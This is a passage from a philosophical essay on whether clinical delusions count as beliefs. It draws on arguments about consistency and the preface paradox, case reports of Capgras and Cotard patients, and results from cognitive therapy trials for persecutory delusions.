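When a friend points this out, Beth can accept that the butler did it, give up one of the four, or stubbornly do neither. Williams considers the last response irrational but possible. Refusing to think it through does not stop Beth from believing that the butler is innocent.

Williams describes a puzzle. Suppose Ada believes the axioms of arithmetic but, because someone misinformed her, also believes that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. The axioms imply the theorem, so her beliefs are inconsistent. In classical logic, every proposition follows from an inconsistent set, so if she has to believe whatever follows from her beliefs, she has to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Most people probably have some hidden inconsistency in their beliefs, so the same would be true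 of nearly everyone. Any obligation that belief brings should therefore be more like an obligation to repair inconsistencies when they come to light.

### Beliefs that a person cannot revise

An obligation to repair something seems to require the ability to repair it. Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, uses this idea to derive a claim about what believers can do from a claim about what they ought to do:

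1. If a person believes *p* and has strong enough evidence against *p*, which nothing else she knows defeats, she has an obligation of rationality to revise the belief.
2. If a person has an obligation of rationality to revise a mental state, she is able to revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
3. So if a person believes *p* and has such evidence against it, she is able to revise the belief with those mechanisms and skills.

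For Helton, a person revises a belief by becoming less confident of it, suspending it or dropping it. The person need not be able to do this at will, just as people can fall asleep or recognise a voice without choosing to.

Helton supports the second step with examples. If a Mandarin text in front of someone would correct her mistaken belief, she might be irrational to keep the belief if she reads Mandarin fluently, but not if she cannot read it. One could say that only the fluent reader has the evidence, so Helton adds a different case. A person in the middle of a long proof has everything she needs to reach the conclusion, but cannot draw it because she is at the limit of what her mind can handle. Helton thinks this person has no obligation to draw it.

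Only mechanisms and skills matter here, not other mental states. A woman may be so fond of a friend that she cannot accept overwhelming evidence that the friend stole from her. Helton says this woman still has the skills to revise her belief but affection keeps her from using them, so her conviction can be a belief. The same would be true of the parent in Noordhof's example who cannot accept that her son committed a crime, if love is all that prevents her.

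Although Helton is concerned with evidence, one could argue in the same way about consistency. If a believer ought to resolve a conflict among her beliefs, she must be able to. This would give Currie and Ravenscroft a much better version of the step that caused them trouble. Indifference does not cancel an obligation, but inability often does. They could say that a patient who *cannot* bring his delusion into line with his beliefs has no obligation to do so, and therefore does not believe it. (The comparison with debt is awkward for this version too, since a debtor with no money still owes it. But Helton's principle covers only obligations of rationality.)

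Helton tests her view on a case in which someone cannot revise an otherwise ordinary conviction. Sheryl has good reason to think that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. Then a small brain lesion leaves her unable to change her mind about this, though her thinking is otherwise normal. When the market moves to Sundays, she sees the flyers, her friends keep telling her, and she even comes across the market on a Sunday. She still tells everyone that it is on Fridays, and she turns up every Friday to shop. Helton's view implies that Sheryl does not believe that the market is on Fridays.

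Most people would surely say that she does, because she says it sincerely, acts on it and reasons from it. Helton replies that none of these is enough for belief:

- **Sincere assertion.** A man who deceives himself may sincerely say that his husband is faithful while believing that he is not.
- **Action.** The children in Velleman's example, who pretend to be elephants, act on the pretence.
- **Reasoning.** A student who wants to prove that no triangle has four sides may suppose that one does and reason from there.

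Helton also does not think that all three together are enough. In the novel *Uncle Vampire*, a teenager called Carolyn insists that her uncle is a vampire, and acts and reasons accordingly. He has in fact been molesting her. Helton thinks that Carolyn believes this and uses the fantasy to cope with it. If the fantasy were a belief, it would depend for its existence on another belief that contradicted it, and Helton knows of no other case like that.

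But Carolyn has a rival belief about her uncle and a painful reason to avoid it, whereas Sheryl has no other opinion about when the market is held. Before the lesion Sheryl believed that it was on Fridays, and afterwards her speech, plans and actions stayed the same until the market moved. It would be strange if the lesion had turned her belief into a mere supposition without anyone, including Sheryl, being able to notice a difference in her.

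Helton holds that people are obligated to revise a belief only if they are able to. She concludes that Sheryl does not believe that the market is on Fridays, since Sheryl would then be obligated to revise a belief that she is unable to revise. But perhaps the obligation applies only to people who are able to revise their beliefs, or perhaps it is not really an obligation. Ganapini suggests that the norm may be evaluative, meaning that it separates good believing from bad without telling anyone what to do. Helton comes close to this herself when she writes that "a norm is a measuring tape, not a whip". Someone can fall short of such a norm even if she is unable to meet it.

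Ganapini also describes a man too depressed to see how much other people love him. While it lasts, the depression damages his ability to assess the evidence, rather than just interfering with its use. We would still say that he believes nobody loves him. Helton could deny this, as she does with Sheryl, and she admits that her view revises the ordinary concept of belief. But the more such cases there are, the less reason we have to accept the revision. If she is right, though, whether delusions are beliefs depends partly on whether patients can revise them, and evidence from therapy bears directly on that.

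### The preface paradox

In 1965 David Makinson described a case in which a person knows that her beliefs are inconsistent and seems to have done nothing wrong. An author has carefully researched every claim in her book and believes each one. But she also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that there is surely an error somewhere. Her beliefs cannot all be true, because if every claim in the book is correct, the preface is wrong.

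Suppose that the book makes 100 independent claims, each with a 0.99 probability of being true. The probability that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The probability that at least one is false is therefore about 0.63, so the author should think it more likely than not that her book contains an error. If belief requires more confidence than that, suppose instead that the book makes 459 such claims. The probability of at least one error is then above 0.99, and she has as much reason to believe that the book contains an error as she has to believe any single claim in it.

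A defender of the consistency norm can say that the author does not really believe each claim and only thinks it very likely. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, replies that some emotions depend on belief, and that high probability is not enough for them. A man can hope that the dog is in the yard when he thinks only that it might be, but to be *pleased* that it is there he has to believe it. Similarly, if all but one of a large enough group of prisoners in a yard attacked a guard, it would be extremely likely that Uncle Vic, who was among them, took part, but it would be unreasonable to blame him on that basis alone. A letter from an aunt who saw him do it would justify blame, even if it left the reader less certain of his guilt than the numbers did.

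Littlejohn then gives a version of the preface paradox in which a woman receives 100 letters, each from a trusted relative and each reporting a different person's death. She believes them and grieves. Each letter is 95% likely to be accurate, so she should expect about five to be wrong. Nearly everyone would allow her to go on believing them all, since otherwise people could hardly ever believe what others tell them. Then a reliable source tells her that exactly one letter is mistaken. Each letter is now 99% likely to be accurate, so she has better reason to trust each one, but she also knows that they cannot all be right. If consistency is a requirement, she now has to stop believing some or all of the letters. Littlejohn thinks that she can rationally go on believing all of them, and believe the source as well.

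The best reply comes from Martin Smith, whose work Littlejohn discusses at length. Smith thinks evidence supports a belief when the belief's being false would require a special explanation. A lottery ticket can win without any special explanation, however unlikely the win is. But if a trusted relative wrongly reports a death, something must explain her mistake. On this view, a person's rational beliefs are always consistent.

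Smith's view also gives a reason why the source's news should matter so much. Before it arrived, an error in any of the letters would have been surprising. Afterwards the woman knows that there is an error somewhere, and the letters are like lottery tickets in that no further explanation is needed for why the error is in one rather than another.

Smith also argues from a criminal case in which 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot and records show that only one of them paid. He thinks a court should convict none of them on this evidence, because convicting all 100 would amount to deliberately convicting an innocent person. By the same reasoning, believing all 100 letters would amount to deliberately accepting a falsehood.

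Littlejohn answers that knowing that at least one of your beliefs is false is different from knowing that a particular one is false. He compares this with a view in ethics that considers people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. In T. M. Scanlon's example, a broadcaster should interrupt a World Cup final to save a technician from agonising electric shocks, however many fans are watching, because no single fan has a complaint as serious as his. Littlejohn thinks we should consider beliefs one at a time too. For each letter, the woman can believe something that is almost certainly true, or she can suspend judgement and give up something she could almost certainly have known. He recognises that not everyone accepts this approach to beliefs.

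If, as Smith's view implies, the woman can no longer rationally believe any of the letters, she should stop grieving for all 100 people, although she knows that 99 of them are dead. That seems worse than accepting that her beliefs are inconsistent. Littlejohn claims only that his argument works for at least one important kind of belief, but that is enough to challenge a norm that is supposed to apply to every belief. The case also challenges Ganapini's condition, since the woman notices that her beliefs conflict, leaves them as they are, and still believes the letters.

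### Large conflicts and direct contradictions

The preface paradox does not show that every contradiction is harmless. The more beliefs a conflict involves, the more confident a person can reasonably be of each. If *n* propositions cannot all be true, at most *n* − 1 of them are, so if her credences obey the laws of probability, their average cannot be higher than (*n* − 1)/*n*.

| Conflicting beliefs | Number | Highest possible average credence |
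|---|---|---|
| "This woman is my wife" and its denial | 2 | 0.50 |
| "I am dead", "The dead cannot talk" and "I am talking" | 3 | 0.67 |
| Beth's four beliefs about the murder and her belief that the butler is innocent | 5 | 0.80 |
| The author's 100 claims and her preface | 101 | 0.99 |

An author can reasonably be very confident of each claim in her book and fairly confident of the statement in her preface that at least one of them is false. But nobody can reasonably be confident both that a woman is his wife and that she is not. Littlejohn can therefore reject a general requirement of consistency while observing that most philosophers still think it irrational to believe a proposition and its denial.

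The two cases also differ in what the person can do about the conflict. The author does not know where her mistake is. If she gave up one claim at random to remove the inconsistency, she would probably lose a true belief and keep the error. If she gave up all 100, she would lose about 99 true beliefs. So she can sensibly leave her beliefs as they are while still caring about getting things right, and she would correct the error if a reviewer found it. A man who notices that he both accepts and denies that a woman is his wife knows exactly where the conflict is, and he could end it by changing his mind about one thing. If the conflict does not bother him, he cannot use the author's case to defend his indifference.

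Currie and Ravenscroft could therefore limit their premise to small conflicts that a person has noticed and can locate. This would avoid the preface paradox while covering the contradictions that interest them. But the indifferent patient could still be a believer who breaks this narrower norm.

### Accounts without a consistency requirement

Some defenders of the doxastic view, including Bortolotti (2011) in *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions*, argue that philosophers have idealised belief. Psychological research suggests that ordinary beliefs often fit badly with one another, lack evidence, resist change and have little effect on behaviour. If these faults do not stop ordinary convictions from being beliefs, Bortolotti argues, they should not stop delusions either. She compares a patient to a researcher who dismisses evidence against her own theory but accepts the same sort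 of evidence against a rival one. The patient's resistance is greater, but Bortolotti thinks it is roughly the same kind of irrationality. Her position is modest in that she claims only that the doxastic view does at least as well as the alternatives, and does not expect it to explain everything about delusions.

Tumulty (2012) points out that this comparison could also support the opposite conclusion. If delusions and some everyday irrational states are alike, perhaps none of them are beliefs. This view has some appeal because it upholds the standards we apply to belief. But it implies that the stubborn researcher might not believe the theory she has spent years defending, which is hard to accept when she acts on it, argues for it and plans her work around it. Murphy (2012), in *The Folk Epistemology of Delusions*, agrees with Bortolotti that opponents of the doxastic view set the standard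 for belief too high. He suggests that people may call something a delusion when they take it to be a belief but cannot explain it in everyday psychological terms.

Bortolotti's comparison works well against anyone who demands general coherence, but less well against someone who demands only that people give up a direct contradiction when they notice it. This is because Bortolotti's examples give less evidence that ordinary people calmly accept plain contradictions. A researcher who favours her own theory, for instance, is biased, but she does not both accept and deny it.

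Kengo Miyazono's approach can allow even for that failure. In their joint paper, Miyazono and Bortolotti ask why a state should have to behave like a belief to be one. A kidney has the function of filtering waste from the blood because earlier kidneys were selected for doing so. If it stops filtering, it is still a kidney, though a diseased one. They suggest that something similar may be true of beliefs. Frank Ramsey described a belief as a "map of neighbouring space by which we steer". On this model, a belief is a state whose function is to represent the world more or less accurately and guide action, and a state could have that function but fail to perform it.

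One might object that nobody could identify a belief that did not behave like one. Miyazono and Bortolotti reply that a broken thermometer makes it harder to find out how warm a room is, but the room still has a temperature. In *Mad Belief?*, Schwitzgebel (2012) considers the extreme case of a belief with none of the usual causes or effects. He observes that such a belief is impossible on theories that require every belief to play the normal role. Miyazono and Bortolotti would see this as a reason to question those theories.

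On their account, a delusion is a belief if the mechanisms that produce ordinary beliefs also produce it and the mechanisms that use ordinary beliefs also use it, even if some of them are working badly. Miyazono and Bortolotti think it very likely that the same mechanisms produce delusions and ordinary beliefs, because people form some beliefs in response to experience, and delusions seem to begin with abnormal experiences. According to one influential theory of schizophrenia, a disturbance in the brain's dopamine system makes trivial events seem important, and the delusion is the person's explanation of why they seem that way.

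But this evidence does not rule out imagination. Currie and Jureidini held that perception triggers imagining even more easily than it triggers belief, so a strange experience could lead to either. Because both respond to experience, researchers would have to know more about their mechanisms to decide between them.

If delusions turn out to be malfunctioning beliefs, the demand for consistency could still apply to them. Perhaps one function of the mechanisms that manage beliefs is to keep them consistent. The mechanisms of a patient who is indifferent to inconsistency would then be failing at that function, as a diseased kidney fails at its own. This would preserve much of Currie and Ravenscroft's account of belief, since beliefs should still be consistent. But it would reverse their conclusion about delusions, because the patient's indifference would be a symptom of a disordered belief.

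Peter Clutton goes further in *A New Defence of Doxasticism about Delusions* (2018). He drops the requirements of rationality and appropriate behaviour and defines belief by what it is like to judge that something is true. Judging that it is raining, for example, feels different from merely entertaining the thought. If a patient has the experience of judging that an impostor has replaced his wife, he believes it, however little it affects his other beliefs or his conduct. Clutton can therefore accept nearly everything that opponents of the doxastic view say about patients and still hold that delusions are beliefs.

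Clutton's account conflicts directly with Currie's. If an imagining felt to a patient exactly like judging, Clutton would have to say that it *was* a belief, and the mistake that Currie described would be impossible. But clinicians have difficulty establishing what a delusion feels like to a patient, because they have to rely mainly on what he says.

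## What case reports show about patients and contradiction

Psychiatrists and neurologists usually describe patients with rare delusions one at a time, and they often record what a patient said when somebody pointed out a problem with the delusion. To test Currie and Ravenscroft's argument against these reports, we need to ask whether the patient noticed that the delusion conflicted with something else he thought, whether the conflict bothered him, and whether he tried to resolve it. The argument is strongest for a patient who noticed the conflict and did not care about it.

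### Patients who noticed a conflict

JK, whose case Young and Leafhead described in 1996, was convinced that she was dead. Noordhof recounts that she admitted she could feel her heart beating, and that people in general would not feel this unless they were alive, but then declared herself an exception. So she noticed the conflict and removed it. The claims "I am dead", "I can feel my heart beating" and "Nobody who is dead can feel her heart beating" cannot all be true unless the last is changed to "Nobody who is dead, apart from me, can feel her heart beating".

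This is poor reasoning, since the only reason to accept the exception is that it saves the delusion. But Ganapini treats any attempt to restore coherence, even a poor one, as a sign of belief. Noordhof adds that people often exempt themselves from rules they otherwise accept. For example, a smoker may agree that smoking shortens lives and still expect to reach ninety.

The writer Esmé Weijun Wang has described her own episode of Cotard delusion. Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, quotes her account of waking her husband before dawn to tell him that they and their dog were dead, and that she now had a second chance. When he gently said that he thought she was alive, she took this as only his opinion. She found the evidence of her body harder to dismiss. Mind Hacks' *an earlier death* (2014) reproduces a passage in which Wang recalls that she became more agitated the more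 she reminded herself that she had a moving body and a heart that pumped blood. People become agitated in psychosis for many reasons, and Wang was writing from memory, but she connects her agitation with the reminders.

Currie could say that both women only imagined they were dead, and that they were troubled or made excuses because they mistook this imagining for a belief. But his account was meant to explain why patients are indifferent to inconsistency, and these women were not indifferent to it.

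In 1979 Alexander, Stuss and Benson reported on a man who maintained that he had two families. According to Flores, he recognised that this was "unbelievable" and sensed that something was not quite right, but he kept saying it. He comes closer to the patient Currie and Ravenscroft need, because he saw a difficulty, felt at most uneasy, and did not try to resolve it. However, the difficulty he saw was that his story was wildly improbable. A man can consistently think that he has two families and that nobody would believe him, just as a lottery winner can call her win unbelievable and still spend the money.

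### The man whose parents were impostors only by sight

Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997), in *Capgras syndrome*, describe DS, a 30-year-old man who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. He recovered much of his speech and intelligence but came to regard his father, and less firmly his mother, as an impostor. His parents said he never mistook them for impostors on the telephone.

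Despite appearances, DS need not have contradicted himself here. He could consistently think that his real father was on the telephone and that an impostor was living in the house. He would have contradicted himself only if he had also accepted that they were the same man. One way to find out whether he would accept this was to have his father telephone him from the next room, in plain view.

DS responded when someone raised a difficulty in his story. Asked why the man would pretend to be his father, he said that this was exactly what surprised him, and suggested that his father had hired the man to look after him and pay his bills. His father later tried to trick him by walking into his room, announcing that he had sent the impostor away to China, and introducing himself as the real father. DS accepted this for a while. He said that his father had brought him to the laboratory and that the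 other man had gone back to China. A week later, he said that the impostor had returned.

At each stage DS's story was far-fetched but consistent. This consistency does not by itself support the doxastic view, because a game of make-believe can be consistent in the same way. A child who pretends that there is a dragon in the kitchen may agree that it has flown to China, and a week later say that it is back. But DS also brought up his delusions unprompted. He sometimes took himself to be a double too, and he once mentioned that somebody had sent a cheque to "the other DS". On another occasion he asked his mother whether she would still love him if the real DS ever returned, which is hard to interpret as part of a game.

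Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest that a full Capgras delusion may require both an injury that removes the feeling of familiarity and a second injury that damages a mechanism in the right half of the brain that checks for consistency. In their view, the left half preserves consistency by explaining away any discrepancy, and the mechanism on the right normally restrains it. A patient with both injuries would be eager to remove inconsistency, rather than indifferent to it, but too easily satisfied with his explanations.

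Their experiments support the part of this proposal that concerns feeling but did not test the proposed consistency mechanism. They measured how much DS's skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, changed when he looked at photographs. In three tests over six weeks, he did not respond significantly more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, whereas five of six students did. Hirstein and Ramachandran call this result highly tentative because it comes from a single patient.

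### Patients who seemed untroubled

Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, gives a more striking example of apparent indifference. A woman said that her husband was dead and also that he was a patient in the same hospital as she was, and she did not seem to see a problem. She may have failed to connect the two thoughts, as people often do, though rarely when the conflict is so obvious. The argument requires a patient who sees the contradiction and does not mind it. Her two statements do not show whether she was such a patient, and to find out, someone would have had to ask her whether both could be true.

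In 1993 Buchanan and colleagues reported how 79 patients responded when an interviewer presented them with a possible contradiction to their delusions. Tumulty gives the results separately for patients who sometimes acted on their delusions and patients who did not:

| Response to the contradiction | Patients who sometimes acted on their delusions (23) | Patients who did not (56) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 9 (39%) | 45 (80%) |
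| Changed how convinced they were, at least during the interview | 12 (52%) | 8 (14%) |
| Explained it in a way that fitted the delusion | 1 (4%) | 0 |

(These figures leave four patients unaccounted for.)

Tumulty thinks that someone who believed a delusion would explain the contradiction away, as DS did when he said that his father might have hired the impostor. Only one of the 79 patients did so. She finds it implausible that something merely inhibited all the other 78 from doing so, and concludes that many of them lacked tendencies that distinguish believing from imagining. But 20 of those 78 changed their conviction instead, which is often a better way to deal with a contradiction. Her argument is stronger for the 54 who ignored what the interviewer told them. Some may not have seen a contradiction, and others may have been tired of arguing with doctors, but that is unlikely to explain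 every case.

Patients who never acted on their delusions were twice as likely to ignore the contradiction as patients who sometimes acted on them. We would expect this if some patients believed their delusions and others were in a different kind of state, but also if all of them believed their delusions and some were more withdrawn.

### Inaction and action

A patient who draws no practical conclusions from a delusion may never have connected it with his other beliefs. Tumulty cites two studies, discussed by Young, in which 30 per cent of Capgras patients had friendly feelings towards the supposed impostors. One man was grateful to his absent wife for arranging such a nice substitute. Young also found it odd that patients who can tell a doctor about an impostor do not call the police to report the missing relative.

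Some patients do try to report the disappearance. One was the man with dementia who went to look for his real wife, in a case Lucchelli and Spinnler published in 2007. A doctor who had seen him only at home, chatting pleasantly with the woman he took for an impostor, might have concluded that he had no interest in where his wife had gone.

Noordhof describes a similar mixture in a man who thought his wife was a former colleague he disliked. He was prepared to leave hospital and let her look after him, but when she tried to kiss him he grew angry and brandished his walking stick. He later told his doctor that his wife would not have liked another woman kissing him. He had drawn a sensible conclusion from the delusion and what he knew about his wife.

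Noordhof also mentions a mother who thought her daughter was an impostor and who refused food for fear of poison. People with Cotard delusion sometimes stop eating and washing. One man was convinced that he had a second head belonging to his wife's suspected lover, and he shot at it.

The figure philosophers cite most for how often such cases occur comes from *Psychiatric, neurological and medical aspects of misidentification syndromes* (Förstl, Almeida and colleagues, 1991), a review of 260 case reports. In 46 of these, or 18 per cent, the patient was reportedly violent. Flores presents this as the proportion of 260 Capgras patients who attacked a supposed impostor, and Wilkinson also applies the figure to Capgras delusion.

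But only 174 of the 260 patients had Capgras syndrome. The other 86 had different forms or combinations of misidentification. Some had Fregoli syndrome, in which the patient takes strangers for someone he knows in disguise, and others had reduplicative paramnesia, in which he thinks that a place or an object has a duplicate. The rate of violence among the Capgras patients therefore can't be calculated from these totals. It could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 46 violent patients had Capgras syndrome, to 26 per cent, if all of them did.

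A violent patient may not be acting on his delusion either. Tumulty points out that Förstl and colleagues do not say whether the violence made sense from the patient's point of view. A man with dementia may hit his wife because he is frightened or confused, whoever he takes her to be. Tumulty also thinks it significant that violence is not more common, since many delusions would seem to give patients a reason for it. This point is weaker, because people who think someone means them harm are more likely to avoid him than to attack him. In a study Tumulty cites, 96 of 100 patients with persecutory delusions said they had done something in the previous month to protect themselves, such as avoiding a place they thought dangerous.

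Estimates of how many patients act on their delusions also vary with the question and with who answers it. In a 1993 study by Wessely and colleagues, informants who knew the patients said that 77 per cent had "definitely or probably" acted on a delusion in the past month. When asked only about the patient's main delusion, the figure fell to about half. According to Tumulty, patients' later accounts of their own actions often don't match those of these informants.

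### Noordhof's excusing conditions

Noordhof thinks the doxastic view can accommodate these mixed results. In his view, delusions rarely contradict a patient's other beliefs directly, and even JK, his most extreme example, found a way to reconcile the two.

Some delusions seem to have little connection with the rest of a patient's thinking. Noordhof accounts for these by appealing to excusing conditions, which explain why a state can lack the usual effects of a belief and still be one. Distress can be such a condition. If a man fully accepted that a stranger had taken his wife's place, he would have to rethink most of his daily life, so he has a motive not to dwell on it.

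Strange experiences may also interfere, because they compete with ordinary ones. A man with Capgras delusion may see an impostor but hear his wife's voice. Noordhof mentions a depressed patient with Cotard delusion whose body and experiences of eating felt unreal to her, although other experiences and other people contradicted the delusion. Social pressure makes the competition worse. Relatives and doctors keep telling the Capgras patient that he is wrong, and Noordhof suggests that this can affect him even if he rejects what they say. It may make him more suspicious of them and distract him from the danger he believes his wife is in.

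These excuses suit some patients better than others. A man might avoid thinking about his missing wife because the thought is unbearable, but the man who was grateful for the substitute had evidently thought about it and found it bearable. Tumulty raises a different problem for the appeal to strange experience, in response to Bayne and Pacherie, who used it to defend the doxastic view before Noordhof did. Such an experience may explain why a patient adopts a delusion, but it is less clear why it would stop him from thinking it through. If a woman looks like an impostor every time her husband sees her, he would seem to have more reason to worry about his wife.

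Noordhof's answer has to depend on the competing experiences, such as hearing a familiar voice. If these experiences are what hold the patient back, a man who finds his wife's voice as strange as her appearance should worry more about his "real" wife than a man who still recognises her voice. Researchers could compare such patients, although they might have trouble finding enough of them.

### Blocked and absent dispositions

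Tumulty objects that defenders of the doxastic view often confuse two ways a person can fail to do what a believer would do. She works with Schwitzgebel's account, on which believing something is having a certain cluster of dispositions, or tendencies to act, think or feel in some way when the circumstances are right. The person may fail because something blocks a disposition they have, or because they lack the disposition.

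Suppose a woman planning a surprise party for a friend thinks the planning is going well. She will not say so while he is in the room, but she is still disposed to say it and will do so once he has left. Tumulty contrasts her with a man who took a vow of silence twenty years ago. At first the vow may only have stopped him from saying what he thought, but after so long he may have lost the tendency to say it at all. If so, the vow explains his silence but does not excuse it in the sense that matters here, because he no longer has a disposition for the vow to block.

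The repaired version of Currie and Ravenscroft's argument fails if a patient still has the tendency to keep his delusion consistent with his beliefs but something blocks it. The argument may succeed if the patient has lost the tendency.

Bayne and Pacherie suggest that patients may fail to act on their delusions because they fear doctors will detain them. Tumulty accepts this as an excuse, but thinks it needs an extra assumption. A loving husband who thought someone had kidnapped his wife would normally accept a short stay in hospital if it helped him rescue her. His fear would excuse him only if, for example, he also thought he could not look for her from inside a hospital.

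She is more doubtful about loss of motivation, which Bayne and Pacherie also mention. Sometimes it may be like a lack of fuel in an engine that is otherwise ready to run. But in schizophrenia people can lose motivation because they have trouble seeing a benefit as important or keeping it in mind. A man with this difficulty might not search for his wife because he cannot hold on to the thought that she is gone and in danger. His lack of motivation would then result from not fully believing that she is missing, so it could not excuse his failure to act on the belief.

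Removing the supposed obstacle can help to distinguish a blocked disposition from an absent one. If a man who has never mentioned the police asks for them as soon as he is sure that nobody will detain him, he probably had the disposition all along. If he still shows no interest, fear was not the only thing stopping him. The speed of the change also matters. The woman planning the party can speak freely as soon as her friend leaves, but the silent man might need time to get used to talking even if someone released him from his vow.

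Doctors can also look for times when the obstacle is weaker or the patient has more at stake. The man who took his wife for a disliked colleague accepted her help until she tried to kiss him, when he suddenly became angry. His anger suggests that he had been disposed to treat her as someone else even while he accepted her help. Noordhof also cites Christodoulou's observations of patients with delusions about doubles. Many of them closely watched the people they misidentified and questioned them about the past, and did so again while recovering. That fits the idea that something had blocked their tendency to check the delusion, though they may instead have lost the tendency and regained it.

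Neither method is fully reliable. A drug that restores a patient's energy may also weaken his delusion, so that by the time he could search for his wife, he no longer thinks she is missing. And if the obstacle is permanent brain damage, doctors cannot remove it. Questioning a patient can also prompt him to make a connection he had not already made. DS may never have wondered why anyone would impersonate his father until someone asked him. His answer shows that he could connect the delusion with what he knew about fathers and bills, but not that he would have done so unprompted.

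### What single cases can prove

One well-described case can refute a general claim. JK's case counts against the claim that patients with delusions never care about inconsistency, and the case of the man with the walking stick counts against the claim that they never draw conclusions from their delusions. Similarly, a single patient who agreed that two of his convictions contradicted each other, and did not mind, would prove that such indifference occurs. Showing that one of those convictions was not a belief would still require a philosophical argument.

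Single cases cannot show how common any of this is. Doctors are more likely to write about patients who surprise them, and a man who cheerfully accepts an impostor may surprise them as much as one who attacks an impostor. Adding up published cases, as Förstl and colleagues did, does not remove this bias. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* instead searched the medical records of a mental health service and identified 34 people with Capgras delusion, in addition to 84 whom Bell and colleagues had found in another service's records in 2017.

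A search of this kind can find cases that nobody would have thought worth publishing. But it depends on what clinicians chose to write down, and they have more reason to record that a patient threatened his wife than that he contradicted himself and did not seem to mind.

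## What therapy trials and evidence tasks show about revision

Clinicians may not record that a patient contradicted himself and did not mind, but therapists who treat delusions look for contradictions. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), they help the patient compare the delusion with other things he accepts, and record how sure of it he is before and afterwards. Their results help show whether patients can revise their delusions. If they can, they meet Helton's condition on belief, and Currie and Ravenscroft can no longer argue that a patient has no obligation to resolve a conflict because he cannot resolve it.

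### How a therapist tests a delusion

Suppose a man is convinced that his neighbours mean to attack him, and for a year he has gone to the corner shop only after dark. His therapist first gets to know him because, as Flores notes, the therapy is unlikely to work unless he trusts her enough to accept the evidence she offers. She then asks how sure he is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and why. He might say 90, and explain that the neighbours stop talking whenever he walks past.

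Next they look together for anything that does not fit. Perhaps the neighbours also stop talking when the postman walks past, or have had plenty of chances to attack him and never taken one. As Bayne and Pacherie put it in a passage Flores quotes, the therapist "gently invites the patient to question" whether he ought to believe what he does, rather than telling him that he is wrong.

Then they agree on a test, and on what each result would mean. The man predicts that if he walks to the shop in daylight, without his usual precautions, the neighbours will attack him. He goes, nobody touches him, and he rates his conviction again. He now has to deal with three claims that cannot all be true:

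- The neighbours will attack me as soon as they get the chance.
- Walking to the shop in daylight gives them the chance.
- I walked to the shop in daylight and they did not attack me.

He can remove the inconsistency by giving up either the first claim or the second. He might give up the second by deciding, for instance, that the neighbours saw the therapist waiting at the corner and held back. In that case he can make the trip again without her. The method depends on his seeing the conflict and minding it enough to change something. A patient who did not mind inconsistency at all would agree that the three claims conflict and stay as convinced as before.

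In 1990 the psychologists Paul Chadwick and Fergus Lowe tried questioning followed by tests of this kind with six people who had long-standing delusions, and most of them became less convinced. Six patients are too few to show how often the method works or how it compares with other kinds of help. Researchers need larger trials that randomly assign people to the therapy to find that out.

### What the trials found

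Researchers usually report the results of such trials as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual patients differ. *Cognitive behavioural therapy for the treatment of schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, reports an effect size of 0.36 on delusions at the end of treatment (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.51). If patients' scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average patient who had CBT did better than about 64 per cent of those who did not, compared with 50 per cent if CBT had no effect.

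Much of this therapy was for psychosis in general. In a review by Lincoln and Peters (2018), only twelve trials of individual therapy focused on delusions or hallucinations, and only four of those focused on delusions.

The strongest result since then comes from Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*. They recruited 130 patients who had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months and were at least 60 per cent sure of it. Half received the new therapy and half received befriending, in which the same psychologists behaved as a good friend would and talked mostly about everyday topics. This is a demanding comparison because two earlier trials had found CBT no better than befriending at the end of treatment.

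Patients in the Feeling Safe group chose among modules on topics such as sleep, worry and self-confidence. According to *Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions*, a later analysis of the same trial, each module took six to eight weeks, and therapists recorded the patient's conviction at every session. Therapists aimed to weaken whatever kept the delusion going and then have patients enter the situations they feared, without their usual precautions, to learn that they were safe.

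| | Feeling Safe | Befriending |
|---|---|---|
| Average conviction at the start | 87% | 86% |
| Average conviction after 6 months, when treatment ended | 49% | 60% |
| Average conviction after 12 months | 50% | 59% |
| Patients less than 50% sure of the delusion after 6 months | 32 of 63 | 22 of 63 |

After adjustment for differences at the start, the Feeling Safe group was 10.7 percentage points less convinced of their delusions at six months than the befriending group. Freeman and colleagues report this as an effect size of 0.86 and believe their effects are the largest found for persistent delusions. But the figure depends heavily on the choice of standard deviation. They used the standard deviation at the start, which was only about 12 points because the trial admitted only patients who were fairly sure of their delusions. By the end it was 27 points in one group and 36 in the other.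 Dividing by the average of those gives an effect of about 0.34, close to the older figure for CBT. The result is still impressive, because the older figure includes comparisons with patients who got no extra attention, and it is harder to do better than befriending.

The standard deviation of the final ratings in the Feeling Safe group was 36 points. It would have been about 29 if the ratings had been spread evenly between 0 and 100, so many must have been towards the two ends of the scale. The average of 49 per cent therefore does not describe a typical patient, because some had more or less given up the delusion while others were almost as sure of it as before. Freeman and colleagues counted patients as recovered if they were less than 50 per cent sure, and on that measure the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

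Garety, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia*, tested a therapy aimed more directly at how patients reason. Eight sessions and a phone app encouraged people to slow down and review their first thoughts. The trial compared 181 people with paranoia who received the therapy in addition to usual care with 180 who received usual care alone. On the trial's main measure, a paranoia questionnaire scored from 32 to 160, the SlowMo group did about 5 points better after 24 weeks, but this difference could be due to chance (effect size 0.20, *p* = 0.06). Interviewers' ratings of conviction improved more clearly, with an effect size of 0.43, but this was one of many secondary measures.

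Garety and colleagues also asked patients whether they might be mistaken about their delusions. Before therapy, 211 of the 361 accepted that they might be. Some may have said so out of politeness, but we would not expect this answer from people whose convictions are closed to evidence. Patients in both groups initially put the chance that they were mistaken at 35 per cent on average. After twelve weeks, the average had risen to 49 per cent with SlowMo and 40 per cent with usual care.

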